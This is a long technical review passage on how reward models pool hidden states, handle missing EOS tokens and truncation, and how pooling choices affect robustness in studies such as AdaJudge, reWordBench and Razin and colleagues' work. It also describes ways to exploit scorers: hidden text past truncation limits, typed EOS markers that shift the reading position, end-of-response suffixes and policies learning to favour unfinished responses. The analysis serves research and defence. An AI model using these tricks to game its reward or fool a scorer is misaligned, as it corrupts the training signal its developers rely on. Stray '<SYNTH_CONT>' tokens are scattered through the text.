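Larger differences don't prove that the software read the wrong token. Interconnects ran five copies of the same text through DeBERTa, a BERT-style network, and got scores between −1.98 and −2.74. The copies were equally long, so padding could not have caused the spread, and Interconnects attributes it to how the software handles that model's batches. A GPT-NeoX reward model in the same test gave the same score, −1.1133, all five times.

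The ArmoRM user karthikramen described the same confusion in *batched predictions with padding through the model don't seem to work correctly*. Texts scored differently alone than in padded batches. The user first suspected that padding was reaching the head, then checked the code that selects the positions and found it correct. The cause was int8 quantisation, which saves memory by storing the network's weights as 8-bit integers. Another compressed format gave the expected scores.

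The size of a discrepancy is therefore a poor test of whether the software read the wrong token. A better test is to score the same response alone and in a batch, and print the position and token the software selects each time. If the token stays the same but the score changes, the fault is in the computation. This takes a few lines of code and would have settled the RewardBench question.

### Responses that stop without an ending

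A policy normally ends its response with an EOS token. If it reaches the length limit first, even correct selection code won't find an EOS token, and the last token is whatever the policy had just written.

The summary that Huang and colleagues scored token by token had a score of 0.65 at its EOS token. If a length limit had cut it off two tokens earlier, at the word "alone", the software would have read a score of −1.83, and the Bradley-Terry formula would have given the complete summary a 92% chance of being preferred over the truncated one. If the cut had come one token later, at the question mark, the score would have been 0.24 and the chance 60%. Adding a question mark doesn't improve the summary as much as that difference suggests. Both truncated scores are undefined in Huang and colleagues' sense, because training didn't determine them, although other training methods can make the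 scores of unfinished text meaningful.

Although the scores at other tokens are undefined, Huang and colleagues found that they were almost always negative in every policy and reward model they examined, so a response without an ending would usually have scored low by accident. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, uses a similar effect. When a model never finishes its reasoning, the whole unfinished text goes to the reward model, which typically gives it a low score. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes this to the lack of unfinished reasoning in the reward model's training data, but that lack makes the scores unreliable, so some could be high.

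The more cautious approach is to ignore the reward model's output when a response has no EOS token. Huang and colleagues always sample 53 tokens, even if an EOS token comes earlier, then replace everything after the first EOS token with padding and score the result. A response with no EOS token among the 53 gets a fixed score of −1. They call this the EOS trick and suspect that OpenAI's original summarisation project did the same. The trick also discourages long responses.

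Whether −1 is low enough depends on the other scores. Only differences between scores have meaning, so a fixed penalty is arbitrary until the developer sets the zero point. Huang and colleagues shift their scores so that human-written reference summaries average zero. Even then, −1 is not very low. In a sample they print, the reference summary scores −1.66 and the summary from the model before reinforcement learning scores −3.42. On that prompt, running past the limit would have scored higher than either. The trained policies still learned to finish, presumably because they soon found complete summaries that scored well above −1.

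*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) sets a much harsher penalty of −10 for responses that reach its limit of 1,024 tokens. It doesn't rescale its reward models' scores, so the wide margin is sensible. None of the other open implementations in its comparison, which included AlpacaFarm and Quark, used this kind of penalty, known as the EOS trick.

Hugging Face now recommends a weaker form of it in TRL, its library for training language models. The setting in *PPO Trainer* subtracts a fixed amount from the score of a response without an EOS token instead of replacing the score. The example command subtracts 1.0, which would turn the scores for the summary above from −1.83 into −2.83 and from 0.24 into −0.76. The undefined number is still part of the reward, so if the head gave 3.0 where a response broke off, the policy would receive 2.0, more than the 0.65 it would get for the finished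 summary.

*Nemotron-Cascade* gives responses that mix languages the lowest score in the batch minus 10, which puts them last on any scale. Applying the same rule to unfinished responses would avoid both the scale problem and the undefined score, but *Nemotron-Cascade* does not do this.

Systems that score responses by other means also need a rule for scoring unfinished ones. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, scores complete attempts against a written list of criteria and gives incomplete ones a flat −0.5, on the grounds that they can't be assessed reliably. A complete attempt with no reasoning loses 0.6, so if it also earned zero on the criteria, it would score slightly below an incomplete one. In *FrogNano* (2026), a coding agent that solves its task but hits a limit gets 0.5 instead of 1, because the solution can work even if the agent never stopped properly.

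The penalty can also start before the limit. In the larger of the *ReSPO* (2026) experiments, a response of L tokens loses max(0, (L − 4,096)/4,096) points, with a hard limit of 8,192 tokens. A correct answer of 6,144 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1, and a wrong one that reaches the limit earns −2 instead of −1. The score here comes from checking the final answer, so the penalty is meant to control length rather than guard against an undefined reward-model score.

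Unfinished responses are common enough for these choices to matter. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports that models trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, hit a 4,352-token limit on 1.3 to 10.3% of test problems, depending on the training run, and on 20 to 55% of problems unlike those in training. Marking every unfinished response wrong affected the results so much that the paper draws no conclusions from the problems unlike those in training.

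### Text that disappears at scoring

A second length limit often applies when the reward model scores the response. Even if the policy finished its response properly, the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) discards the excess when the prompt and response together exceed this limit.

If the length limit applies during generation, the reader and the reward model receive the same truncated response. If it applies during scoring, the reader receives the whole response but the reward model receives only part of it. Suppose the scorer accepts 2,048 tokens, the prompt has 500 and the response has 1,800. Truncation from the right removes the last 252 tokens, so they have no effect on the score, even if they withdraw the answer, contradict it or advertise a product.

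When software truncates a long response from the right, last-token pooling takes the score from an arbitrary token in the middle of the response. Some software adds an EOS token after the cut, so the head scores from the kind of position it was trained on, but the fragment looks like a finished answer. A check for missing endings will then find nothing wrong in the scorer's input, so it has to run on the tokens that the policy generated. Truncation from the left keeps the ending but discards the start of the prompt, which may contain the question.

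Changing the pooling rule would not recover truncated text, because those tokens never reach the network. Mean pooling would, however, reduce the effect of a missing EOS token. In a 400-token response, losing the EOS token removes one of the 401 terms in the average, while a last-token model loses the only position it uses. But padding can also distort mean pooling. If the program mistakenly includes 100 padding tokens when averaging a 400-token text, they make up a fifth of the average.

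The surest way to keep truncation from cutting the response is to set prompt and response limits that together fit within the reward model's limit. Huang and colleagues allow 512 tokens for the prompt and 53 for the response, and their reward model accepts all 565. If a prompt is too long, they remove its last paragraph instead of cutting it mid-sentence, which shortens one Reddit post in their examples from 519 tokens to 449.

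### Which faults somebody could exploit

The ending hidden by truncation is the easiest to exploit. A person who submits text can put anything past the scorer's limit, and needs only a rough idea of where that limit is, not access to the model or a search. A policy has less reason to do this, because text past the limit doesn't affect its reward. For the same reason, the reward doesn't train the policy to write good endings there, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model constrains them.

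A policy is more likely to exploit the scoring of responses without an EOS token. If unfinished responses score higher than finished ones on some prompts, training will make them more common. This can happen when the fixed score given as a penalty is higher than the scores of ordinary complete responses, or when the software subtracts a small amount from an undefined score. A person usually can't leave out the EOS token, because the scoring software adds the closing tokens.

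If EOS and padding share a token, and the tokenizer converts a typed EOS marker into that token, a submitter may be able to change which position the software reads. Under the first-padding rule with right padding, a marker in the middle of a response moves the reading to the word before it, and causal attention prevents later text from affecting the score. Under the count rule, each marker moves the reading one position earlier, so a submitter could in principle aim it at a favourable word. The rightmost rule prevents this for trailing markers, because it skips them all and they can't influence the earlier position it reads. If padding has its own token, an extra EOS token becomes the reading position. Interconnects notes that texts sometimes end up with two EOS tokens by accident and expects only small problems. A developer can prevent submitters from inserting real EOS tokens by having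 the tokenizer treat markers in submitted text as ordinary characters.

The left-padding error in the count rule, the changes between library versions and the rounding differences are, for most purposes, bugs rather than openings for attack. They depend on which other texts share the batch, and neither a policy nor a submitter normally controls that. Best-of-N sampling will sometimes pick a response because a rounding error raised its score, but the gain is tiny.

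These bugs can still distort research on attacks. Suppose an experimenter uses the count rule to score a response and a copy of it with a k-token suffix in the same left-padded batch. The original is shorter and gets k padding tokens, so the software reads it k positions before its end, while it reads the copy at the correct position. The difference between the two scores then reflects the different reading positions as well as any effect of the suffix. With scores at neighbouring tokens 1 to 3 points apart, a harmless suffix could look like a successful attack.

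## Experiments that change the pooling rule on the same model

Several research groups have trained scorers with the same base model and training data, changing only the pooling rule. Most wanted to know which rule ranks ordinary responses best, so nearly all their results are accuracy figures. Accuracy is weak evidence about vulnerability to suffix attacks, but the comparisons show whether one rule is better in general, and one of the benchmarks comes close to testing manipulated text.

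### AdaJudge's matched baselines

Miao and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison when they built baselines for AdaJudge, their reward model that mixes several pooling rules. They trained three language models (Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on about 40,500 preference pairs each from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons between responses to real conversational prompts. One version of each model computed its score from the hidden state of the last non-padding token, and another used the average of the hidden states of all non-padding tokens. Both versions had the same head, loss and training settings.

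The main test was RM-Bench, a set of response pairs on chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each response comes in plainer and more elaborate versions, and the elaborate ones are longer and more heavily formatted. The better response is the more elaborate one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs. Random guessing would score 50% on either kind.

| Base model | Pooling | Overall | Safety | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
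|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 58.0 | 70.8 | 79.1 | 34.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mean | 54.7 | 64.4 | 79.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 67.6 | 80.8 | 93.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mean | 69.4 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 67.3 | 79.9 | 93.1 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean | 67.3 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B with refinement layers | Last token | 69.2 | 84.7 | 94.6 | 37.0 |
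| Qwen3-4B with refinement layers | Mean | 67.4 | 77.0 | 92.5 | 34.8 |

Overall, last-token pooling scored 3.3 points higher than mean pooling on Phi-3.5-mini, mean pooling scored 1.8 points higher on Qwen3-4B, and the two tied on Qwen3-8B. On a second benchmark, JudgeBench, mean pooling led on all three base models, but only by 2, 6 and 1 pairs out of 350, which is too few to settle which rule is better. The coding score on Qwen3-4B rose from 61.9 to 81.0, a difference of 8 pairs out of 42. The published tables give no margins of error, and retraining the same model with a different random seed could easily move a score by a point or two.

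Miao and colleagues illustrate the pattern they expected with a prompt that asks how to shoplift and a response that suggests using a signal booster or finding blind spots, then adds that it doesn't recommend this. They argue that last-token pooling picks up the refusal at the end and gives a high score, while mean pooling takes in the harmful advice and gives a low one. The disclaimer would then work like a suffix attack, raising the score without changing the advice. If the argument is right, mean pooling should be better at judging safety. It was on the two Qwen models, by 5.0 and 2.7 points, but on Phi-3.5-mini it was worse by 6.4.

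The results fit the pattern even less well when Miao and colleagues added AdaJudge's refinement layers. These are a few small transformer blocks (three for Qwen3-4B) between the language model and the pooling step, with a gate that mixes the blocks' outputs. With these layers, last-token pooling scored 84.7 on safety and mean pooling 77.0, whereas mean pooling had scored higher without them. The overall ranking also reversed, from a 1.8-point lead for mean pooling to a 1.8-point lead for last-token pooling. They suggest that refinement spreads local clues across the whole sequence, where an average can pick them up. That could explain why mean pooling beat last-token pooling on mathematics, 68.0 to 65.0, but not why its safety score fell by almost nine points.

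Part of the reversal may come from a difference in which tokens were averaged. The baseline averages the prompt and the response together, whereas AdaJudge's mean-pooling branch averages only the response. If the test with refinement used that branch, it differed from the baseline in the tokens it averaged as well as in the refinement layers. Either way, these results don't show that judging safety requires averaging or that it requires the last token.

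The hard pairs are the closest the table comes to a test of manipulation, because their wrong answers are longer and more heavily formatted. Every model scored below 50% on them, so reward models with either pooling rule usually preferred the more elaborate wrong answer. The accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs is a rough measure of how much style sways a model. Mean pooling gave a smaller gap than last-token pooling on Qwen3-8B (42.4 points against 58.3) and Qwen3-4B (50.1 against 58.6), but a larger one on Phi-3.5-mini (50.0 against 44.4). On the refined Qwen3-4B, the two gaps were nearly equal, at 57.6 and 57.7. The elaborate style also runs through the whole response, so even a consistent advantage for mean pooling would have been weak evidence about the effect of text added at the end.

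### What the router's weights mean

The full AdaJudge model computes three scores, from last-token, mean and attention pooling, and combines them:

r = π_L s_L + π_M s_M + π_A s_A

A small network called the router takes the prompt and the three pooled vectors as input and sets the weights π, which add up to 1. On average, it gave last-token pooling a relatively small weight in every domain. Miao and colleagues show the weights in a chart without stating figures. The router favoured attention pooling for code and mathematics and shifted towards mean pooling for safety.

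The training loss penalizes routers that put too much weight on one branch, but this penalty can't have raised the last token's share much. On Qwen3-4B, the target for the router's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads the weights, was 0.7. An even split between mean and attention pooling, with no weight on the last token, has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693, so it would have incurred almost no penalty.

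With refinement, last-token pooling alone scored 69.2 on RM-Bench in Miao and colleagues' ablation, compared with 69.5 for attention pooling alone and 70.8 for the full mixture. These scores make their interpretation of the small weight seem too strong. They take it as a sign that the last token alone is generally not enough to judge a response once richer evidence is available.

A suffix can have a large effect even through a score with a small weight, because the three scores come from separate heads and may be on different scales. A 20-point change in a score with a weight of 0.1 moves the total by 2 points, as much as a 4-point change in a score with a weight of 0.5. The attention branch can also put most of its attention weight on the final token. Because the router takes the pooled vectors as input, a suffix can also change the weights assigned to the three scores.

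Replacing plain last-token pooling with AdaJudge's mixture on Phi-3.5-mini raised the overall score from 58.0 to 59.8 but lowered accuracy on hard pairs from 34.7 to 21.1. A higher overall score can therefore hide the fact that a model has become more easily swayed by style.

### Comparisons on other models

The last token had a clearer advantage in an early ablation. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on about 91,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, using four pooling rules. Reading the last token of the text gave the highest accuracy on every test set. Reading the EOS token that follows it was clearly worse, and max pooling was worst. They published the results only as curves, so the exact gaps are hard to state.

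It seems odd that reading the score one position later, at the EOS token, should reduce accuracy so much, since that token can attend to everything the token before it can. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to LLaMA's pre-training, which by their account never included an EOS token, and they suspect that fewer than 200,000 preference pairs were too few to make up for this. Closing markers now appear throughout the training of chat models, so the result is mostly of historical interest. It is still a useful example of a trade-off between accuracy and exposure, because a fixed EOS token stops the writer of a response from choosing the token at the reading position, but in 2023 using one made the reward model less accurate.

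The same ablations give a reason to distrust small differences. When Cheng and colleagues moved the padding from right to left, accuracy stayed about the same on two test sets and dropped clearly on two others. The side the padding is on should not matter that much, because the network masks padding out and LLaMA encodes relative rather than absolute token positions. The drop therefore points to a fault in the code or ordinary variation between training runs, either of which could also distort a comparison of pooling rules.

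In a 2026 ablation, Yang and colleagues found hardly any difference between last-token and mean pooling. Their reward model, built on the vision-language model Molmo2-4B, reads a prompt and all the candidate responses as one sequence and scores each candidate separately. They trained several versions on 73,000 examples and averaged the results over six benchmarks. Last-token pooling scored 64.8 and mean pooling 64.6, a small gap compared with the effects of their other changes. Concatenating, adding or subtracting the hidden states of the first and last tokens gave averages between 62.7 and 63.4, and changing only the activation function in the head gave averages between 60.5 and 64.8.

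Scoring the candidates together also allows an attack that doesn't depend on pooling. Under causal attention, each response can attend to those before it, so a suffix on an early response changes the hidden states of every later one. The suffix could lower the scores of later responses as well as raise the score of the response it's attached to. Yang and colleagues shuffle the order of the responses during training to prevent a bias towards particular positions, but later responses can still attend to earlier ones.

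Averaging did very badly in one study. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a lightweight safety scorer that uses learned weights to combine the outputs of linear classifiers, one trained on each layer's hidden states. They used it for best-of-N sampling from Llama 2 7B on four sets of provocative prompts, then measured the toxicity rate of the selected responses on each set with two automatic safety judges, giving eight rates.

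Without selection, the mean of the eight rates was 41%. Selecting with last-token scores lowered it to 25%, while selecting with averaged scores lowered it only to 40%. Last-token scores gave the lower rate in seven of the eight comparisons, and in the eighth their rate was 0.6 points higher. On the Salad-Bench prompts, selecting with averaged scores was worse than not selecting. The share of toxic responses rose from 35.2% to 43.4% according to one judge, and from 68.3% to 77.3% according to the other.

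This is the only one of these comparisons that puts the scorer under any selection pressure. The averaged scorer evidently overrated many toxic responses. Deng and colleagues suspect that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information. But their classifiers read the hidden states of a network that had not been trained for averaging, and most of its positions hold whatever helps predict the next word. In the AdaJudge baselines, where training could adapt the network to its pooling rule, averaging caused no such collapse. Deng and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to average the hidden states of an unadapted model, but a much weaker reason to avoid mean pooling in reward models trained with it from the start.

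### Scores that add up every token

If a single reading position is risky, it may seem safer to let every token count directly. Implicit reward models, which sum a term for every token, do exactly that. The score measures how much training has raised the response's probability:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π is the language model in training, π_ref is the same model before training and β is a fixed scale.

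Razin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with what they call explicit ones, which apply a linear head to the final hidden state. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. In a small controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as chosen, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of model ranked these perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models got about 2% right. This was far below chance, so training had taught the implicit models to rank the paraphrases backwards.

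This happens because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1. Suppose the chosen response is "Yes", the rejected one is "No", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. A training step raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "No" by 0.1. Renormalizing then lowers every token's log-probability by about 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. The net change in log-probability is about +0.06 for "Yes", −0.14 for "No" and −0.04 for every other token. "Sure" falls by as much as "Nope", so the model learns nothing about which of them is the better answer.

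Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses and frozen hidden states. An implicit reward model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on responses whose tokens never appeared in training, however long the model is trained. With longer responses, accuracy can fall below 50%, because interchangeable words split the same probability, and raising the probability of a chosen response can lower that of its paraphrases.

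An explicit reward model has no such competition. If the hidden states stay fixed and only the head learns, a training step changes the score of any other response y′ in proportion to

h(y′) · ( h(y_c) − h(y_r) )

where h is the final hidden state. A response gains if its hidden state resembles that of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one, whatever words it uses. Language models tend to represent similar meanings similarly, so "Sure" rises along with "Yes". The formula has a less welcome side too. Any ending that moves the final hidden state towards those of chosen responses will also gain, even if it leaves the answer as bad as it was.

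The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained three times. For the tests of wording after chat training, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
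| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

In mathematics, explicit and implicit models were equally good on familiar wording, but the implicit models were reduced to guessing when the wording changed. In chat, explicit models were better on reworded text, although they lost more when the wording changed (8.7 points, compared with 4.4) because they had started from a higher level. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models were ahead by almost 10 points, so the advantage of explicit models is specific to changes in wording.

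Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations for why implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones. One was that implicit models have a harder task, because the model that judges responses must also be able to write good ones. They trained both kinds to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models judged new examples slightly better than the explicit ones (99.3% against 98.0%), even though they couldn't produce a single correct route.

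Another possible explanation, more relevant to pooling, is that an implicit score depends on hidden states in the middle of a response, which may mislead because they reflect only part of it. To test this, the researchers trained explicit models on the hidden states of all the intermediate tokens as well. They found that using many positions did not account for the gap, which comes instead from scoring with token probabilities.

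The comparison is therefore evidence against the general idea that a score is safer if every token contributes to it, but not against mean pooling, which averages hidden states and involves no competition between words. An average's one protection against added text is that it dilutes it, and a sum doesn't do this. A suffix adds its own terms to an implicit score, and a longer suffix can add more of them.

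### Harmless padding and a harm detector

The closest direct test of pooling against added text concerns a detector of harmful prompts, not a reward model. The detector, HERALD, from *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, uses the hidden states of a language model that processes the prompt. In each layer, it measures how closely the last token's hidden state lines up with a direction that separates harmful prompts from safe ones. It condenses these measurements into seven features, such as the final value, the average and how steadily the values rise across layers. A network with 288 parameters then uses the features to classify the prompt as harmful or safe.

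The last-token detector's F1 score fell from 86.3 to 81.5 when 200 harmless tokens followed the prompt. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.) The score fell less with max pooling. The last-token detector's loss of 4.8 points is moderate, about as large as HERALD's average lead of 4.3 points over the better of two simpler detectors on Llama 3.1 8B.

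The result supports the idea that last-token reading is sensitive to what comes at the end, even when the added text wasn't designed to do harm. But it is a poor guide to which pooling rule would protect a reward model, because attackers want to lower a harm detector's score and raise a reward model's. Max pooling helps the detector because harmless filler can't lower a maximum over tokens, but it would expose a reward model because one high-scoring token anywhere is enough to raise the score.

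HERALD also trains much less of the network than developers usually train in a reward model. It freezes the language model and learns only the directions and the small classifier, so the language model cannot learn to carry its assessment past the filler. A reward model trained in the usual way might learn to do so if that helped it fit the preference data.

### Why accuracy cannot replace an attack test

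Miao et al., Cheng et al., Deng et al. and Yang et al. all compared scorers with different pooling rules, but none added hostile suffixes and measured how much each scorer's output changed. Their accuracy figures don't establish that the more accurate rule is also harder to fool.

Benchmark accuracy depends only on which of two ordinary responses scores higher, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. If a reward model overrates a friendly closing line by 2 points and both responses in a pair end with such a line, both scores rise by 2 and the ranking doesn't change. But if an attacker adds the line only to the weaker response, that response gains 2 points on the other. Two reward models could therefore rank every benchmark pair the same way, yet change their scores by very different amounts when the same suffix is added.

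A reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to its robustness. On RM-Bench, the last-token version of Qwen3-4B ranked 74.3% of pairs correctly when the two responses had matching styles, but only 35.0% when the worse response had the more elaborate style. Conversely, max pooling was the least accurate rule in the 2023 ablation but handled harmless padding better than last-token pooling in the detector test.

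A direct test would need a common unit, such as the standard deviation of each model's own scores, because different pooling rules can produce scores on different scales. In the explicit models that Razin and colleagues trained on chat data, the scores of two responses to the same prompt typically differed by about one standard deviation, so a suffix that adds that much would reverse many rankings. The tester should also search for the most damaging suffix separately for each rule. A suffix tuned against a last-token model may fail on a mean-pooled model that is still vulnerable to a different suffix, and an attacker who knew the pooling rule would look for that one.

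## Tests with small edits to ordinary responses

Researchers can test a reward model by making one fixed edit to many ordinary responses, by hand or by rule, and comparing the scores before and after. This doesn't require searching for the most damaging text. Such edits matter mostly in training, where a policy can write them by chance. Whether the results are relevant to last-token pooling depends on where the researchers put the edit and whether they also tried it elsewhere in the text.

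### Why an edit needs a position control

A sentence that raises a response's score by 2 points when added at the end might raise it just as much at the start. A position control tests for this by adding the same sentence at the start, in the middle and at the end of the same response, and comparing the three changes in score.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested how the position of a wrong answer affects a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, rather than a reward model. The model was given school mathematics problems along with worked reasoning. It adopted the wrong answer 59% of the time when the last step of the reasoning stated it, but only 2% of the time when the same answer appeared in a header before the question.

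*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found a case where misleading text had more effect when it came earlier. It added the text to questions that a language model otherwise never got wrong. Moving a bare note ("the answer is X") from after the answer options to before the question lowered the error rate by 7.8 points, but the same move raised it by 27.3 points when the note included a rationale.

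The added text also has to be the same length in each place. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied rewards based on written criteria and compared material appended to an answer with the same material worked into it. At similar lengths, the reward changed by 41.4 points for appended material and 40.3 for integrated material in medicine, and by 19.5 and 18.4 in science. In an earlier comparison, the appended text was far longer than the integrated text, and the results for different subjects were 31 points apart, a spread that disappeared once the lengths matched.

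Classifier reward models have had little testing of this kind. Nikulkov put extra words both before and after a correct answer, but used different words in each place and tested only one question.

### The 28 changes in reWordBench

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest set of small edits. It changes the response pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better.

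Nine of the changes use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text, adding a made-up Twitter handle, or writing the prompt in a simple cipher. Another ten imitate accidental noise, such as typing errors, a missing word, translation into Spanish and back, or letters replaced by look-alikes from another alphabet. The remaining nine target particular subjects. Four alter Python code, one alters the format of mathematical answers, and four wrap a harmful request in a known jailbreak prompt.

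Wu and colleagues measure robustness by the drop in ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly before the edit minus the share after it. They count only the pairs to which the edit applies. They chose rankings over raw scores because an edit such as added quotation marks might fairly lower a response's score for style, but should lower both responses' scores by about the same amount.

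The tests covered seven classifier reward models, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, and three generative judges. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter classifier, the unweighted average of the published drops is 9 points for the template changes, 10 for the noise and 20 for the targeted changes. The classifier that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

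The next table groups the edits by position. It shows the published drops in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the seven classifiers. A negative value means accuracy rose.

| Edit | Where the text changes | Average drop | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handle | End | −1 | −9 to 2 |
| Web link | End | 0 | −5 to 2 |
| Five empty phrases ("and true is true") | End | 2 | −13 to 7 |
| The other response's code | End | 55 | 31 to 78 |
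| Ten quotation marks on each side | Start and end | 0 | −4 to 2 |
| "# bad" on every line of both responses | Throughout | 1 | −22 to 20 |
| "# bad" on the better response, "# good" on the worse | Throughout | 61 | 40 to 86 |
| Random letters inserted | Throughout | 6 | −5 to 18 |
| Better response quoted before the instruction | Prompt | 20 | 3 to 43 |
| Better response quoted after the instruction | Prompt | 12 | −1 to 29 |

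### What the end edits show

Adding ten quotation marks to the end of each response did not change the reward models' average accuracy in ranking responses, even though the final characters were then unrelated to the answer. The models must still have carried information about the answer to the final token, as a network with last-token pooling can learn to do.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because both responses in a pair received the same kind of ending, and an equal shift in both scores doesn't change their ranking. Wu and colleagues found that some changes with little effect on accuracy still shifted the raw scores a lot.

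One classifier, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, became 13 points more accurate when the empty phrases followed the text. It also improved with "# bad" on every line and with some kinds of typing error. These gains are hard to interpret because it had ranked only 71% of the original pairs correctly, compared with about 90% for most of the others, despite being near the top of the leaderboard. Something in the test set-up, such as the chat template, may have lowered its original score.

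The code edit is far more informative because it isolates the effect of order. Wu and colleagues appended the rejected snippet to the chosen one, and the chosen snippet to the rejected one. Every snippet ends in a return statement, so the appended code never runs and the first snippet still determines whether the response works. Both edited responses contain the same two snippets in opposite orders, so a reward model insensitive to order would get about half the pairs right.

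The seven classifiers' accuracy ranged from 13% to 50% and averaged 33%, which means that on average they favoured the response that ended in the correct code two times out of three. This is the best evidence in reWordBench that the end of a response has extra influence on the score.

The cause is less clear. Three classifiers scored between 47% and 50%, which shows no preference for either order, and three scored between 13% and 21%. All six are sequence classifiers, which normally read the last token, so the pooling rule alone cannot explain the difference. The three with the strong preference are all built on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the cause is the base model or the training data. A reward model may also have learned to treat a second block of code as a corrected attempt, which is a reasonable assumption for most real responses. Skywork's generative judge of the same size got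 62% right, compared with 15% for its classifier, but the two differ in training as well as in how they produce a score.

The "# bad" and "# good" comments had an even larger effect, lowering accuracy to an average of 27%. The difference between the labels caused the drop, since putting "# bad" on both responses changed accuracy by only about a point on average. But the labels appear on every line, so the better response ends with "bad" and the worse one with "good", and the effect of the final word can't be separated from that of the earlier labels. Putting the labels on only the first line, and then on only the last, would separate the two effects.

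Two edits quote the better response inside the prompt, either before or after the real instruction, and add an instruction to ignore the quotation. They also resemble a position control, but show the opposite effect. The quotation did more harm before the real instruction than after it for six of the seven classifiers, and equal harm for the seventh. The instruction to ignore it is worded slightly differently in the two edits. Neither edit changes the response, so the result concerns distractions in the prompt. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a last-token model always reacts most to the text nearest the end.

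Changing the answer format also alters text near the end of many responses. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one gives it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork's 8B classifier dropped from 95% to 73%, as correct solutions scored lower and wrong ones higher. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the formats, which could happen under any pooling rule.

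### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also propose a remedy. They had Llama-3-70B-instruct paraphrase each training response, and penalised the reward model for scoring the paraphrase differently from the original. With s as the human score and ỹ as the paraphrase of y, the loss for each example is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

They set α to 10 in the main experiments. If a response and its paraphrase score 3.0 and 2.5, the second term adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the loss. For comparison, they trained another model that treated the paraphrases as extra examples with the same human score. They trained all the models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored conversations.

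| RewardBench category | Standard: original → edited | With penalty: original → edited | Drop, standard | Drop, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 16.6 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 | 15.8 |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, and by more than the extra examples did. Part of that reduction came from the penalised model's lower accuracy on the original pairs. On hard chat, the drop shrank by about 8 points, but accuracy on the edited pairs rose by only 3.6 points. On safety, the penalised model had a smaller drop but was less accurate on both the original and the edited pairs.

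The remedy also worked on edits unlike paraphrases. In best-of-64 sampling and in fine-tuning on the selected responses, an automatic judge preferred the output chosen by the penalised model in up to 59% of comparisons. The published averages don't report the end edits separately. A paraphrase changes the last words along with all the others, so the penalty should somewhat reduce the model's sensitivity to how a response ends, but no more than its sensitivity to the rest of the text.

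Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, got a similar improvement by changing only the training data. They recreated 23 of the reWordBench edits and tested preference models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 60.0% on the edited pairs. Their method raised it to 67.9% by adding rewritten answers that were better or worse in one respect, and pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and marked as ties. Since the network's design stayed the same, at least some of the brittleness comes from gaps in the ordinary training data.

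### Position bias in the prompt

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a true position test, though they varied the prompt rather than the response. They gave five reward models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option to different places in the list. Each model scored responses that chose one of the options, and the researchers recorded how often the correct response scored highest.

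For the multiple-choice version, the paper summarises the deviations across positions as 2 to 28%. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was highest for a DeBERTa model, at 27.7 points on school mathematics. For the best model, Skywork's Llama-based one, it was as low as 0.8 points on a general-knowledge test. But the response in this version names the option's letter ("The answer is A"), so a bias towards particular letters could produce some of the effect.

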